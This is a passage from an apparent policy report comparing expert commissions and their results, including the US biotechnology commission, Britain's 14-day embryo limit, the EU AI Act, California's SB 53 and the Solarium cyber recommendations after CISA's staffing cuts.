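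The newsletters give no running total for the $15 billion. They report that House appropriators added money for some biotechnology programs in their fiscal 2027 bills, but those bills were not yet law. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said on November 23 that Congress still had to agree on that year's appropriations (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*, in *Defense Daily*).

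### Waiting for the 2027 defense bill

The commission's last opportunity is the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Both armed services committees approved versions with biotechnology provisions in June 2026. NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026) says the House committee's bill included research prizes, small biological factories the Army could take into the field, and access to a Pentagon fund for strengthening industry. The Senate committee went further on safety. According to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026), its bill would require the Pentagon to write a framework for judging whether AI models create biosecurity risks and bar it from buying models that don't comply.

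These provisions depended on a bill that had lost much of its usual support for reasons unrelated to biotechnology. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reported that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July because they opposed Trump's war in Iran. The House passed its own version the following week by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the defense bill to the Senate.

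There was no final law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House-passed version with the Senate committee's. The provisions listed above are therefore proposals, and it is not yet clear which Congress will keep.

The commission still exists. NSCEB's *Latest Work* lists statements and studies through the autumn, most recently a newsletter dated November 4, 2026. Its authority ends on December 31. If the NDAA slips into 2027, the people who drafted these proposals and know their history will have no official role in the final negotiations, although Young and the other legislators may still be in Congress. The executive director, Caitlin Frazer, has asked outside organizations to each choose one new action to continue the work in 2027. This would be less follow-up than Solarium's recommendations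 have had from a permanent staff.

### Sponsors, vehicles and the argument about China

The three bodies asked for some of the same things, above all for someone in the White House to take charge, but they differed in almost everything else.

| | Graham-Talent | Blue Ribbon panel | NSCEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Congress | Private donors | Congress |
| Members | Private citizens, many of them former officials | Former officials and legislators | Four serving legislators, with outside experts |
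| Main legislative route | A separate bill, which failed | The NDAA for fiscal 2017 | The NDAAs for fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| Main argument | Terrorists may attack | The country is unready for an attack or epidemic | China may win a technological race |

Private sponsorship gave the Blue Ribbon panel a freedom that the others didn't have. No statute set its end date, so it could criticize the government's strategy in 2018, review its own advice after COVID-19 and publish a new blueprint in 2024. It could also define its subject broadly, from hospitals to farm animals. But no committee had appointed its members or promised to read its report. Its members also couldn't introduce bills, while the four legislators on NSCEB could do so within a day.

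The argument about China probably helped NSCEB too. Governments must pay every year to prepare for an epidemic that may not happen, and voters may never notice if the preparation works. Competition with China gives legislators a visible opponent and offers companies contracts and investment. When Young and others introduced a bill to collect genetic information from plants, animals and microbes on public land, its supporters included Eli Lilly, Ginkgo Bioworks and Twist Bioscience. This fits the view that influence follows interests, though the supporters also included scientific societies such as the Paleontological Society and the Helminthological Society of Washington.

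The rivalry can also encourage weak reasoning. In June 2026 the commission published an analysis arguing that China was using the "playbook" in its report and moving faster than the United States. China may well be doing many of the things the commission recommends, but the commission had also said that China made biotechnology a priority 20 years ago, long before the report was published.

Because sponsorship, membership, route and argument all changed together, we can't tell from the record which mattered most. Comparing two of NSCEB's recommendations is more informative. The commission wanted a coordinating office in the White House and senior officials responsible for biotechnology in the departments. The same legislators supported both ideas with the same warnings about China. Congress gave the Pentagon its official and its office within nine months of the report. The White House office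 was the commission's first priority, but in September 2026 Young was still asking for a biotechnology leader there who "has the president's ear" (Maddox 2026, *Why a US senator wants a biotech leader in the White House*). The Pentagon office fell within the armed services committees' jurisdiction, and it didn't require a president to accept another coordinator or other departments to accept coordination.

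A health measure can sometimes use the same route if its sponsors keep it small and tie it to the military. The House committee's 2027 bill includes a trial of wastewater monitoring at certain bases, along with a system meant to detect germs nobody knew to look for. Such monitoring might have given useful warning of COVID-19, but a trial on military bases would leave most of the country uncovered.

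## Can commissions win limits on an industry? Advice on regulating AI

Congress has been less willing to impose requirements on companies than to tell agencies to hire, plan or reorganize, as the Solarium Commission's stalled draft bills showed. But this record doesn't settle whether expert panels can win limits on an industry, because the American security commissions mostly wanted industry's help and seldom asked for binding rules.

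Since 2018 the European Union, California, the United Nations and the US House of Representatives have each asked a panel how to govern AI. The EU and California later passed laws that bind AI companies. The UN set up a scientific panel and a series of meetings, and Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law.

An older British case shows more clearly how a panel's limit can become law, because the rule was simple and its whole history is known.

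### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government appointed a committee of 16 people, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to advise on fertility treatment and research on human embryos. In 1984 the committee recommended creating a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories, and making it a crime to keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization.

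The committee chose 14 days because the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, appears at about day 15. Until then an embryo can still split into twins, so one could argue that it is not yet a single individual. Warnock cared less about the exact day than about having a number. People will always disagree about when an embryo acquires moral status, but a court can tell whether a scientist broke a 14-day limit.

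Three members of the committee opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for research. Tama's findings suggest that such open dissent should have hurt the report, and at first the report seemed to fail. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favor of a bill by Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, that would have banned embryo research. Opponents stopped the bill only by using up the time available for it.

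After that vote, British scientists had good reason to want regulation. Two leading medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority that applied the 14-day limit, and researchers and patients campaigned for Warnock's plan as the alternative to a ban. The government eventually introduced a bill and let members of Parliament vote as they wished on research. In April 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow it up to 14 days, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law that November.

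The limit also hardly restricted researchers at the time, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Laboratories did not come close to 14 days until 2016. Once the rule began to get in the way of experiments, pressure to change it grew. In November 2024 the regulator that the 1990 law had created proposed extending the limit to 28 days.

### Europe's expert group

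In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. It asked them to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. The members had only nine months to write the guidelines, and some of them criticized the deadline, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Smuha had coordinated the group's work at the European Commission.

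The guidelines, published in April 2019, list seven requirements for trustworthy AI, such as human oversight, technical safety, privacy and accountability, and include questions developers can use to check a system. The European Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so Smuha thinks critics who complained that they weren't binding should have criticized the mandate instead.

The June 2019 policy recommendations came closer to asking for laws. Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) counts 33. One was that governments consider a mandatory assessment for AI that could significantly affect people's lives, and another would require AI systems to disclose that they are not human. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organization whose founders contributed to the document, also lists a ban on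 mass scoring of individuals, limits on biometric tracking, and restrictions on automated lethal weapons.

Much of the document promoted AI, calling for investment, training and faster adoption by business and government. Access Now, a digital rights organization with a member in the group, welcomed the proposed ban on scoring. But it complained in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the "overriding aim" was to get AI into use as widely and quickly as possible.

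### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, was responsible for drafting "red lines," meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He worked with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI that hides what it is. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the guidelines. The final text calls these subjects "critical concerns."

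Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members who worked for companies and three who worked for industry associations, together half of the 52-member group. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten came from consumer protection and civil rights organizations. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organization BEUC said the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google and Microsoft, had worked to play down the risks and delete the red lines. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. In slides for an event at the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated."

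Smuha replied that the group had to adopt its documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that any member could have published a dissent. None did, and Metzinger signed too. He later wrote that the guidelines were a compromise he was not proud of but were the best in the world on the subject, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

Both accounts can be true. A consensus rule stops companies from writing the text alone, but it also lets them block a sentence they dislike. This tends to favor whoever wants a weaker document, because deleting a demand is easier than getting 52 people to agree on one.

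Industry pressure doesn't explain every cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI that becomes independent of human control. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, and only a footnote survived. Smuha confirms that members argued about this subject until the last hour of their last meeting, and that their views often didn't divide between industry and everyone else.

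The European Commission refused to release members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data, which made the question of influence harder to settle. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*, an investigation that reported the refusal, also noted that Access Now itself received money from technology companies. Daniel Leufer of Access Now answered that his organization had still criticized the industry's dominance and pushed for regulation.

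### What reached the AI Act

In July 2019, three weeks after the group delivered its policy recommendations, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission. In February 2020, within that period, the Commission published a discussion paper instead. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, two ethicists from the group complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts.

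The bill followed in April 2021. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) presents it as fulfilling von der Leyen's promise and responding to requests from the European Parliament and the leaders of the member states. The EU would therefore probably have legislated without the expert group. But the group influenced the bill's contents. The Commission wrote that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had tried out. The final Act has separate articles on data governance, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, all subjects covered by the group's seven requirements.

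The table compares some of the group's policy advice with the law that the EU published in July 2024 and amended in 2026.

| Advice of June 2019 | The AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban mass scoring of individuals | Bans scoring people on their behavior or character if this leads to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated harm | Kept, with conditions |
| Consider mandatory traceability, audits and prior oversight for AI with a significant effect on people's lives | Requires risk management, records, human oversight and a conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Kept, but delayed |
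| Refrain from unjustified biometric tracking and identification | Bans some uses, but lets police identify people in public in real time for listed purposes | Weakened |
| Monitor and restrict automated lethal weapons | Does not cover military AI | Absent |

Whether the ban on scoring applies depends heavily on context, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A city that used residents' parking fines to deny their children school places would probably break the law, while a bank that judged borrowers by their repayment history probably would not. The European Commission had proposed a ban only for public authorities, and legislators strengthened it in one respect by extending it to private organizations, according to Genicot (2025), in *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*.

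The law therefore partly restored Metzinger's red lines, five years after the expert group removed the term. Elected politicians could adopt prohibitions without the agreement of 52 experts, half of them from industry. The Parliament and the member states also added a chapter, absent from the 2021 bill, on general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The expert group deserves little credit for that chapter, because it had reduced its discussion of highly capable future AI to a footnote.

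### The delay to Europe's rules

The Act's first prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most of the requirements that came from the expert group were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act before then and postponed them.

High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and education now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, a delay of 16 months. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. One reason for the delays was that the technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, were not ready. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards only in October 2026.

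The amendments also added limits, banning the use of AI to make nonconsensual intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). The bans took effect on December 2, 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of companies that make high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly bought time. If she is right, the substance of the group's advice is mostly still in the law. But eight years after the group first met, a company that sells software for screening job applicants does not yet have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and the EU could postpone them again.

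This delay points to a weakness in broad requirements. Although a company can tell whether it has built a system to make deepfakes of naked people, it can't easily tell whether its human oversight is good enough until someone writes a standard. Many of the people who know how to write one work for the companies that must comply.

### California after the veto

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them for anything risky.

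Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative the same month. The group was led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) described its approach as "trust but verify." It published its final report on June 17, 2025, after public comments on a March draft.

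*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of serious incidents, and that outside researchers have legal protection when they test models. MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection among the report's principles. The report neither endorsed nor opposed any bill.

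Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, already had a new bill, SB 53, which originally covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the report, he amended it to require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and cited the working group. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| Advice of June 2025 | SB 53 | Result |
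|---|---|---|
| Make developers disclose their safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Kept |
| Collect reports of serious incidents | Developers must notify the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Kept |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects mainly employees whose job involves managing the risk of serious incidents | Weakened |
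| Have outsiders check developers' claims and protect them legally | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not use any | Weakened |

The order of events is good evidence that the report mattered. The disclosure rules entered the bill soon after the report recommended them, and the governor who had rejected Wiener's earlier bill accepted this one. SB 1047 had already included compulsory safety plans. As Tama found with many security commissions, the experts mainly gave an existing idea more credibility, here with a governor who had appointed them and would have found their advice awkward to reject.

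The law is still much milder than SB 1047. It doesn't require developers to be able to shut models down, and its largest penalty is $1 million per violation. Wiener's July version would have done more for the "verify" in the group's motto by requiring annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before the final vote.

Li's role raised a question about industry influence. She had publicly opposed SB 1047, and the investors in her startup, World Labs, included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had campaigned against the bill. The report gives little sign that she used her position to prevent regulation. Most of the other authors were academics, and their advice on outside testing went further than the law did.

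Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several business associations opposed it. Many of the largest developers had already promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, so the law made that promise legally binding. It also kept their competitors from saving money by not publishing any.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and starting in 2027 California is to publish annual summaries of the incidents developers report. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. That month President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal a state law.

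### The UN and the House

UN Secretary-General António Guterres created a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish official who had worked on the EU's AI Act, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel, regular talks between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and a fund to help poorer countries. The members discussed an international agency with power to enforce rules but decided not to recommend one yet.

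Governments endorsed the panel and the talks within days, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, and scheduled the first two rounds of talks for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A count of adopted recommendations would record this as a quick success, even though the panel may only summarize evidence, not prescribe policy, and neither it nor the talks can require anything of a company. Governments did not create the fund, which would have cost them money. The compact asked only for options on voluntary financing.

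The House task force on AI consisted of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, all serving legislators, so it was not an expert commission. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and advised Congress to proceed in small steps and let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance. The task force did not ask for a comprehensive federal law, so the lack of one does not mean that Congress rejected its advice.

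Including serving legislators from both parties in the task force didn't produce agreement even on who should regulate AI, though it was supposed to help turn advice into law. The task force recommended studying whether federal law should override state AI laws. Five months later the House passed a budget bill that would have halted enforcement of many of those state laws for ten years, and the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1.

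Congress did pass one narrow limit. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The task force had discussed the harm from deepfakes, but the bill was introduced before the task force's report and would probably have passed without it. Several large platforms supported the bill, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

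### When restrictive advice passes

In Brussels and Sacramento, the person who could start or stop a law had already decided there should be one. Von der Leyen had publicly promised a law, and Newsom needed something to replace the bill he had vetoed. The experts helped decide what the law would contain. In Washington, nobody with comparable power had committed to a general AI law, and the UN can't legislate for companies. Britain was slower to act, and Warnock's proposal succeeded only after the government gave it time in Parliament. Advice to create an office or write a strategy also needs a sponsor, but rarely a president or governor willing to confront an industry.

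Clear rules also helped. The 14-day limit, the 48-hour deadline and the ban on social scoring are easy to explain, and legislators could support them without understanding the technology in detail. But numerical limits can become outdated. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so a developer that learns to build equally dangerous models with less computing could avoid many of its duties. The 14-day limit lasted for decades partly because embryologists took that long to reach it, and AI developers will probably make a computing threshold outdated sooner.

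Industry's attitude depended mostly on what it expected if the proposal failed. British researchers feared a total ban. AI companies in California had seen a stricter bill reach the governor's desk, and companies in Europe faced the possibility of 27 different national laws. A moderate rule looked attractive by comparison. But in Washington, the likely alternative was no federal law, which many companies could accept as long as the states did not regulate too much.

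These cases suggest that advice can succeed even when it doesn't give powerful interests more money or authority. Companies did not ask for the AI Act, and some fought it. But the limits that passed most easily, such as requiring companies to publish safety frameworks they had already promised, cost companies little when they were adopted. Legislators dropped or postponed the more expensive demands, above all outside audits and Europe's high-risk requirements.

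Restrictions do have one advantage over what most security commissions propose, which is that a government can impose a duty on a company without spending much. Under SB 53, the duties on developers took effect on schedule, while the public computing cluster, which would have helped researchers and small firms, had to wait for the legislature to appropriate money.

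## What counts as implemented, and does it last?

In 2024, CSC 2.0, the successor to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, reported that the government had fully implemented 39 of the commission's 82 recommendations. A year later it reported 29. Most assessments of commissions use a single count made within a few years of the report, so they would not show a reversal like this one. Solarium's recommendations have five yearly scores, enough to show how much an assessment depends on its date and on the meaning of "implemented."

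### Five scores for the same list

The commission made the first assessment itself in 2021, and CSC 2.0 has made the later ones. The table converts the percentages in Ma's October 2025 assessment into numbers of recommendations and paraphrases each category's definition.

| Category | Definition | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | A law has passed, the president has issued an order, or officials have taken other definitive action | 18 | 25 | 33 | 39 | 29 |
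| Nearing implementation | A bill or order has a clear path to approval, or existing law or policy covers part of the recommendation | 11 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| On track | Legislators or officials are considering it, or there are measurable signs of progress | 36 | 22 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Progress limited | Nobody has rejected it, but no moving bill contains it and there is no known policy action | 13 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
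| Significant barriers | It will probably not move soon, but it is ready for use after a crisis | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The share of recommendations fully implemented rose from 22% in 2021 to 48% in 2024 and then fell to 35%. In the 2022 assessment, 25 recommendations (30%) were in place, or 48 (59%) counting those nearly in place, so a supporter and a sceptic could have cited very different figures from it.

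Tama and Kirchhoff found that commissions that did not follow a crisis had, on average, 31% of their recommendations fully adopted and 17% partly adopted within two years. Solarium's figures for 2022 were 30% and 28%, so it looks average on full adoption and better than average once partial adoption is included. But some of the 28% were bills that hadn't passed yet, and Tama and Kirchhoff looked only at each commission's main recommendations.

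The yearly assessments are at least stricter than the commission's first announcement. In January 2021 the commission said the new defense bill drew on 25 of its recommendations, but later that year it scored only 18 as implemented. Some of the 25 were presumably the studies and diluted versions that Congress passed in place of stronger proposals.

The 2025 assessment also gives a higher figure. Ma writes that "more than three-quarters" of the commission's recommendations are implemented or nearly so, counting the original 82 and 34 from its later papers. But the accompanying chart shows 42 implemented and 37 nearing implementation, or 79 of 116 (68%). "More than three-quarters" would have been correct for the original list in 2024, so it may be left over from the previous edition.

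The October 2025 assessment appears to be the latest, so anyone following what happened to the recommendations in 2026 has to piece it together from news about the agencies.

### What "implemented" covers

CSC 2.0 counts a recommendation as implemented when a law passes, even if nobody has carried out the law yet. The commission wanted Congress to make companies report serious cyberattacks to the government, and Congress passed such a law for critical infrastructure in 2022. Ma describes this recommendation as fully implemented. But the duty to report doesn't begin until CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, issues a final regulation, which was legally due in October 2025. CISA was still finalizing it in September 2026 (Geller 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*), so more than four years after the law passed, no company had yet had to file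 a report under it.

The State Department's cyber bureau shows the opposite problem. The department opened the bureau in April 2022, as Solarium had recommended, and Congress wrote it into law that December. The law is still in force, so the recommendation still counts as implemented under the written definition. But Ma downgraded it to partly implemented in 2025 because of cuts to the bureau's funding and staff.

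The downgrade is sensible, since a bureau without staff can do little. But the definition doesn't include staffing, and it's unclear how consistently CSC 2.0 considered it in earlier years. If some of the 39 programs on the 2024 list were already short of staff, part of the drop to 29 comes from stricter grading.

The second category, "nearing implementation", also combines recommendations moving in opposite directions. A bill about to pass belongs in it, and so does the State Department bureau, which had been fully working a year before. The number of recommendations in this category rose from 26 to 28 in 2025, but that isn't progress if the additions dropped from the category above.

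### A successor that grades its own commission

In the defense bill that enacted Solarium's first proposals, Congress also told the commission to assess progress every year. The commission closed as a government body in late 2021 and continued as a nonprofit with a smaller staff, funded mainly by a think tank, according to CPO Magazine's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission*. That think tank, FDD, also publishes the assessments. The first version of the 2025 assessment listed Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, as Ma's co-author.

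A successor body has a reason to give high scores, which suggest that the commission was worth creating, and a reason to give low ones, which show that the successor still has work to do. The drop in scores in 2025 reflected poorly on the commission, which makes it somewhat more believable, but it also supported the assessment's five opening demands, most of which were for more money, staff or authority.

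The assessments let outsiders check the grades. Ma gives a short explanation for each recommendation, usually with references, whereas the former 9/11 commissioners published their letter grades with little evidence. It is much easier to check whether Congress passed a particular section of a law than whether an agency has "made progress." CSC 2.0 also doesn't say how much lost funding turns a full implementation into a partial one.

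Asking the affected agency is also unreliable, since officials like to report success too. Zegart's method of checking documents and asking at least two sources about each recommendation is better, though it took her years. The Government Accountability Office already tracks what agencies do with its own recommendations. It could do the same for a commission's, and it would have less at stake than the people who wrote them.

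### Why the score fell in 2025

CyberScoop's *US ‘slipping’ on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* describes the 2025 assessment as the first of the five to find that the country was losing ground. Its summary says that nearly a quarter of the implemented recommendations had lost that status. The chart implies a slightly higher share, since a net fall of ten from 39 is 26%. If any recommendations were newly implemented, more than ten must have lost the status.

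Some of the losses were at the State Department. The cyber bureau's first head, Ambassador Nathaniel Fick, left on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and nine months later Trump had not nominated a replacement. A reorganization scattered the department's cyber specialists. The administration also canceled more than $175 million in cyber aid to other countries, including a $95 million contract that had helped train security staff in Eastern Europe.

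The president asked Congress to cut CISA's budget by nearly 17%. House appropriators agreed to only 5%, but by then the agency had already lost almost a third of its staff. It also let contracts lapse. Its CyberSentry program, which Congress put into law in the fiscal 2022 NDAA, watches for attacks on the networks of critical infrastructure companies. Ma cites press reports that lapsed contracts had hampered the national laboratories that analyze the program's data.

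The administration also ended several arrangements for exchanging information between government and industry. It abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had given companies a legally protected way to talk to officials for nearly two decades. Infrastructure operators then pulled back from these discussions because they worried that their confidential data might become public. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of a center that had combined different agencies' intelligence on cyber threats and supported monthly classified briefings for operators.

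Other changes needed only a new order from the president. In 2021 President Biden put security requirements into federal purchasing by executive order, and CSC 2.0 counted the corresponding recommendation as implemented. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to rewrite the purchasing rules, favor cheaper commercial products and remove provisions that no statute required. Ma warns that these provisions include cybersecurity requirements.

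A reversal is sometimes justified. A new president may think an office duplicates another or a rule costs more than it is worth, and commissions sometimes give bad advice. CSC 2.0 measures how closely the government follows the 2020 report, so closing an office for good reason lowers the score as much as closing it carelessly.

### CISA at the end of 2026

Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, reports that CISA's staff had fallen by nearly 1,000 since Trump took office. The agency had not had a Senate-confirmed director since January 2025. In February 2026 the administration removed the acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, after a series of scandals, and Nick Andersen became acting director.

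By September the agency was rebuilding, with about 250 prospective employees waiting for security clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Even if all of them started work, they would replace only about a quarter of the people who had left. Meanwhile, the president's budget for fiscal 2027 proposed cutting another $700 million and nearly 900 positions. Clark and Mannix (2026) write in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* that this could require 900 more layoffs. The number could be lower if some positions are already vacant.

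Nobody has measured well how the cuts affected CISA's work. State and local officials and industry leaders told one senator that the agency had become less responsive, which is informative but not a measurement. In August, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate, and the office was still deciding whether to. A month later, Democrats introduced a bill that would make CISA assess whether it still has the people and skills it needs. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that Republicans had approved some of the cuts and resisted others.

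The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, and they plan aggressive oversight of the cuts, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). Two weeks after the elections, Trump's nominee for CISA director, Michael LoSapio of the data company Palantir, had his confirmation hearing. *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reports that he answered only in general terms when senators asked how he would restore the agency's abilities. New hires and possibly a director are on the way, but Congress has not settled the agency's 2027 budget.

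### Three boards and offices that emptied

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. One member resigned after Bush administration officials heavily edited the board's first report, and in 2007 Congress made the board an independent agency with a broader mandate, according to The Intercept's *The Government’s Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). By March 2017 the five-seat board had only one voting member left and had therefore lost nearly all its powers.

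The board recovered but lost members again in January 2025, when Trump removed the Democrats. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members to conduct oversight business. A federal judge overturned the firings that May (Nextgov/FCW, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). The litigation continued, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The fired members will probably find it harder to win now, although James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging judges in November to protect the board.

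Even in this state, the board issued a staff report in April 2026 on Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, a process that also picks up messages from Americans. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists Williams as the board's only member. The report supported the surveillance powers, and Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, told people not to "fall for it." A spokesperson answered that the full board had adopted rules in October 2024 allowing staff reports without a quorum, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The rules may well permit this, but Congress gave the board five seats so that members of both parties would have to argue about such questions, which a single member can't do.

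The White House pandemic office, which Congress created in December 2022, has a similar but shorter history. Its first director, retired Air Force general Paul Friedrichs, started in August 2023, and the office lost nearly all its staff after Biden left the presidency. Congress had made the office permanent but had not required the Senate to confirm its director, so senators had no nomination hearing at which to ask why the job was empty.

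The Cyber Safety Review Board had no basis in statute. Biden ordered its creation in 2021 to investigate major hacks, much as federal investigators study plane crashes. Its members came from agencies and private companies, and in 2024 they concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese theft of American officials' email. On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory committees, which ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone companies, before it was finished.

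### What protected some reforms

A statute is the protection that commissions most often ask for, but it doesn't separate the survivors from the rest very well.

| Body | Legal basis | Leadership | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Statute | Director confirmed in August 2025 | Working, but still without power over other agencies' budgets |
| CISA | Statute | No confirmed director since January 2025 | Lost almost a third of its staff |
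| State Department cyber bureau | Statute | No ambassador as of October 2025 | Lost money and staff |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Statute | One member out of five | No quorum |
| White House pandemic office | Statute | First director served under Biden | Nearly unstaffed |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Members dismissed in January 2025 | Stopped work |

A statute prevents a president from abolishing an office the way John Bolton abolished the White House cyber coordinator's job in 2018. It also makes recovery easier, because a later president can refill the office without asking Congress to create it again. The privacy board has already come back once. But none of these laws kept the office staffed when the president ignored it or didn't want it to grow.

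Appropriations helped when legislators defended them. The administration wanted to cut $325 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes cybersecurity guidelines that companies and agencies use. Appropriators in both chambers rejected the cut and increased the institute's funding. By then the institute had dismissed about 500 employees, a fifth of its workforce, so the money preserved its ability to hire but came too late to keep them.

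A strong constituency seems to matter more. Solarium recommended greater budget authority for US Cyber Command, the military's organization for cyber operations, and Congress granted it. Like several of the weakened bodies, the command had only an acting head in 2025, but it kept that authority and requested a large increase for one of its research programs. The Pentagon, the armed services committees and an administration that wanted to strike back at foreign hackers all had reasons to support it. CISA's supporters included state governments and many companies, but they had no say in its hiring, and some dealt with the agency only when something went wrong.

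A confirmed leader is useful because that person has a reason to defend the office in budget meetings and answer to the Senate. But having a confirmed leader can also be a result of the president's support, since presidents fill the jobs they care about. Trump's White House was skeptical of the National Cyber Director's office in 2020, but Biden appointed two directors, and Trump nominated a third, Sean Cairncross, in his second term. Presidents of both parties apparently came to find the office useful, which may have protected it more than the law did.

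These few cases, all under one administration, can't show how much each protection contributes. But they suggest that a commission should worry about who will still support its new office in five years, as well as about getting it into a statute.

### A measure with five stages

A more informative score would show separately whether a proposal was written into law, funded and carried out, and what it achieved. Each judgment would need a date because a program can return to an earlier stage. The table applies this method to Solarium's recommendation for a State Department cyber bureau.

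| Stage | Test | End of 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A commission has published the recommendation | Yes, in March 2020 | Yes |
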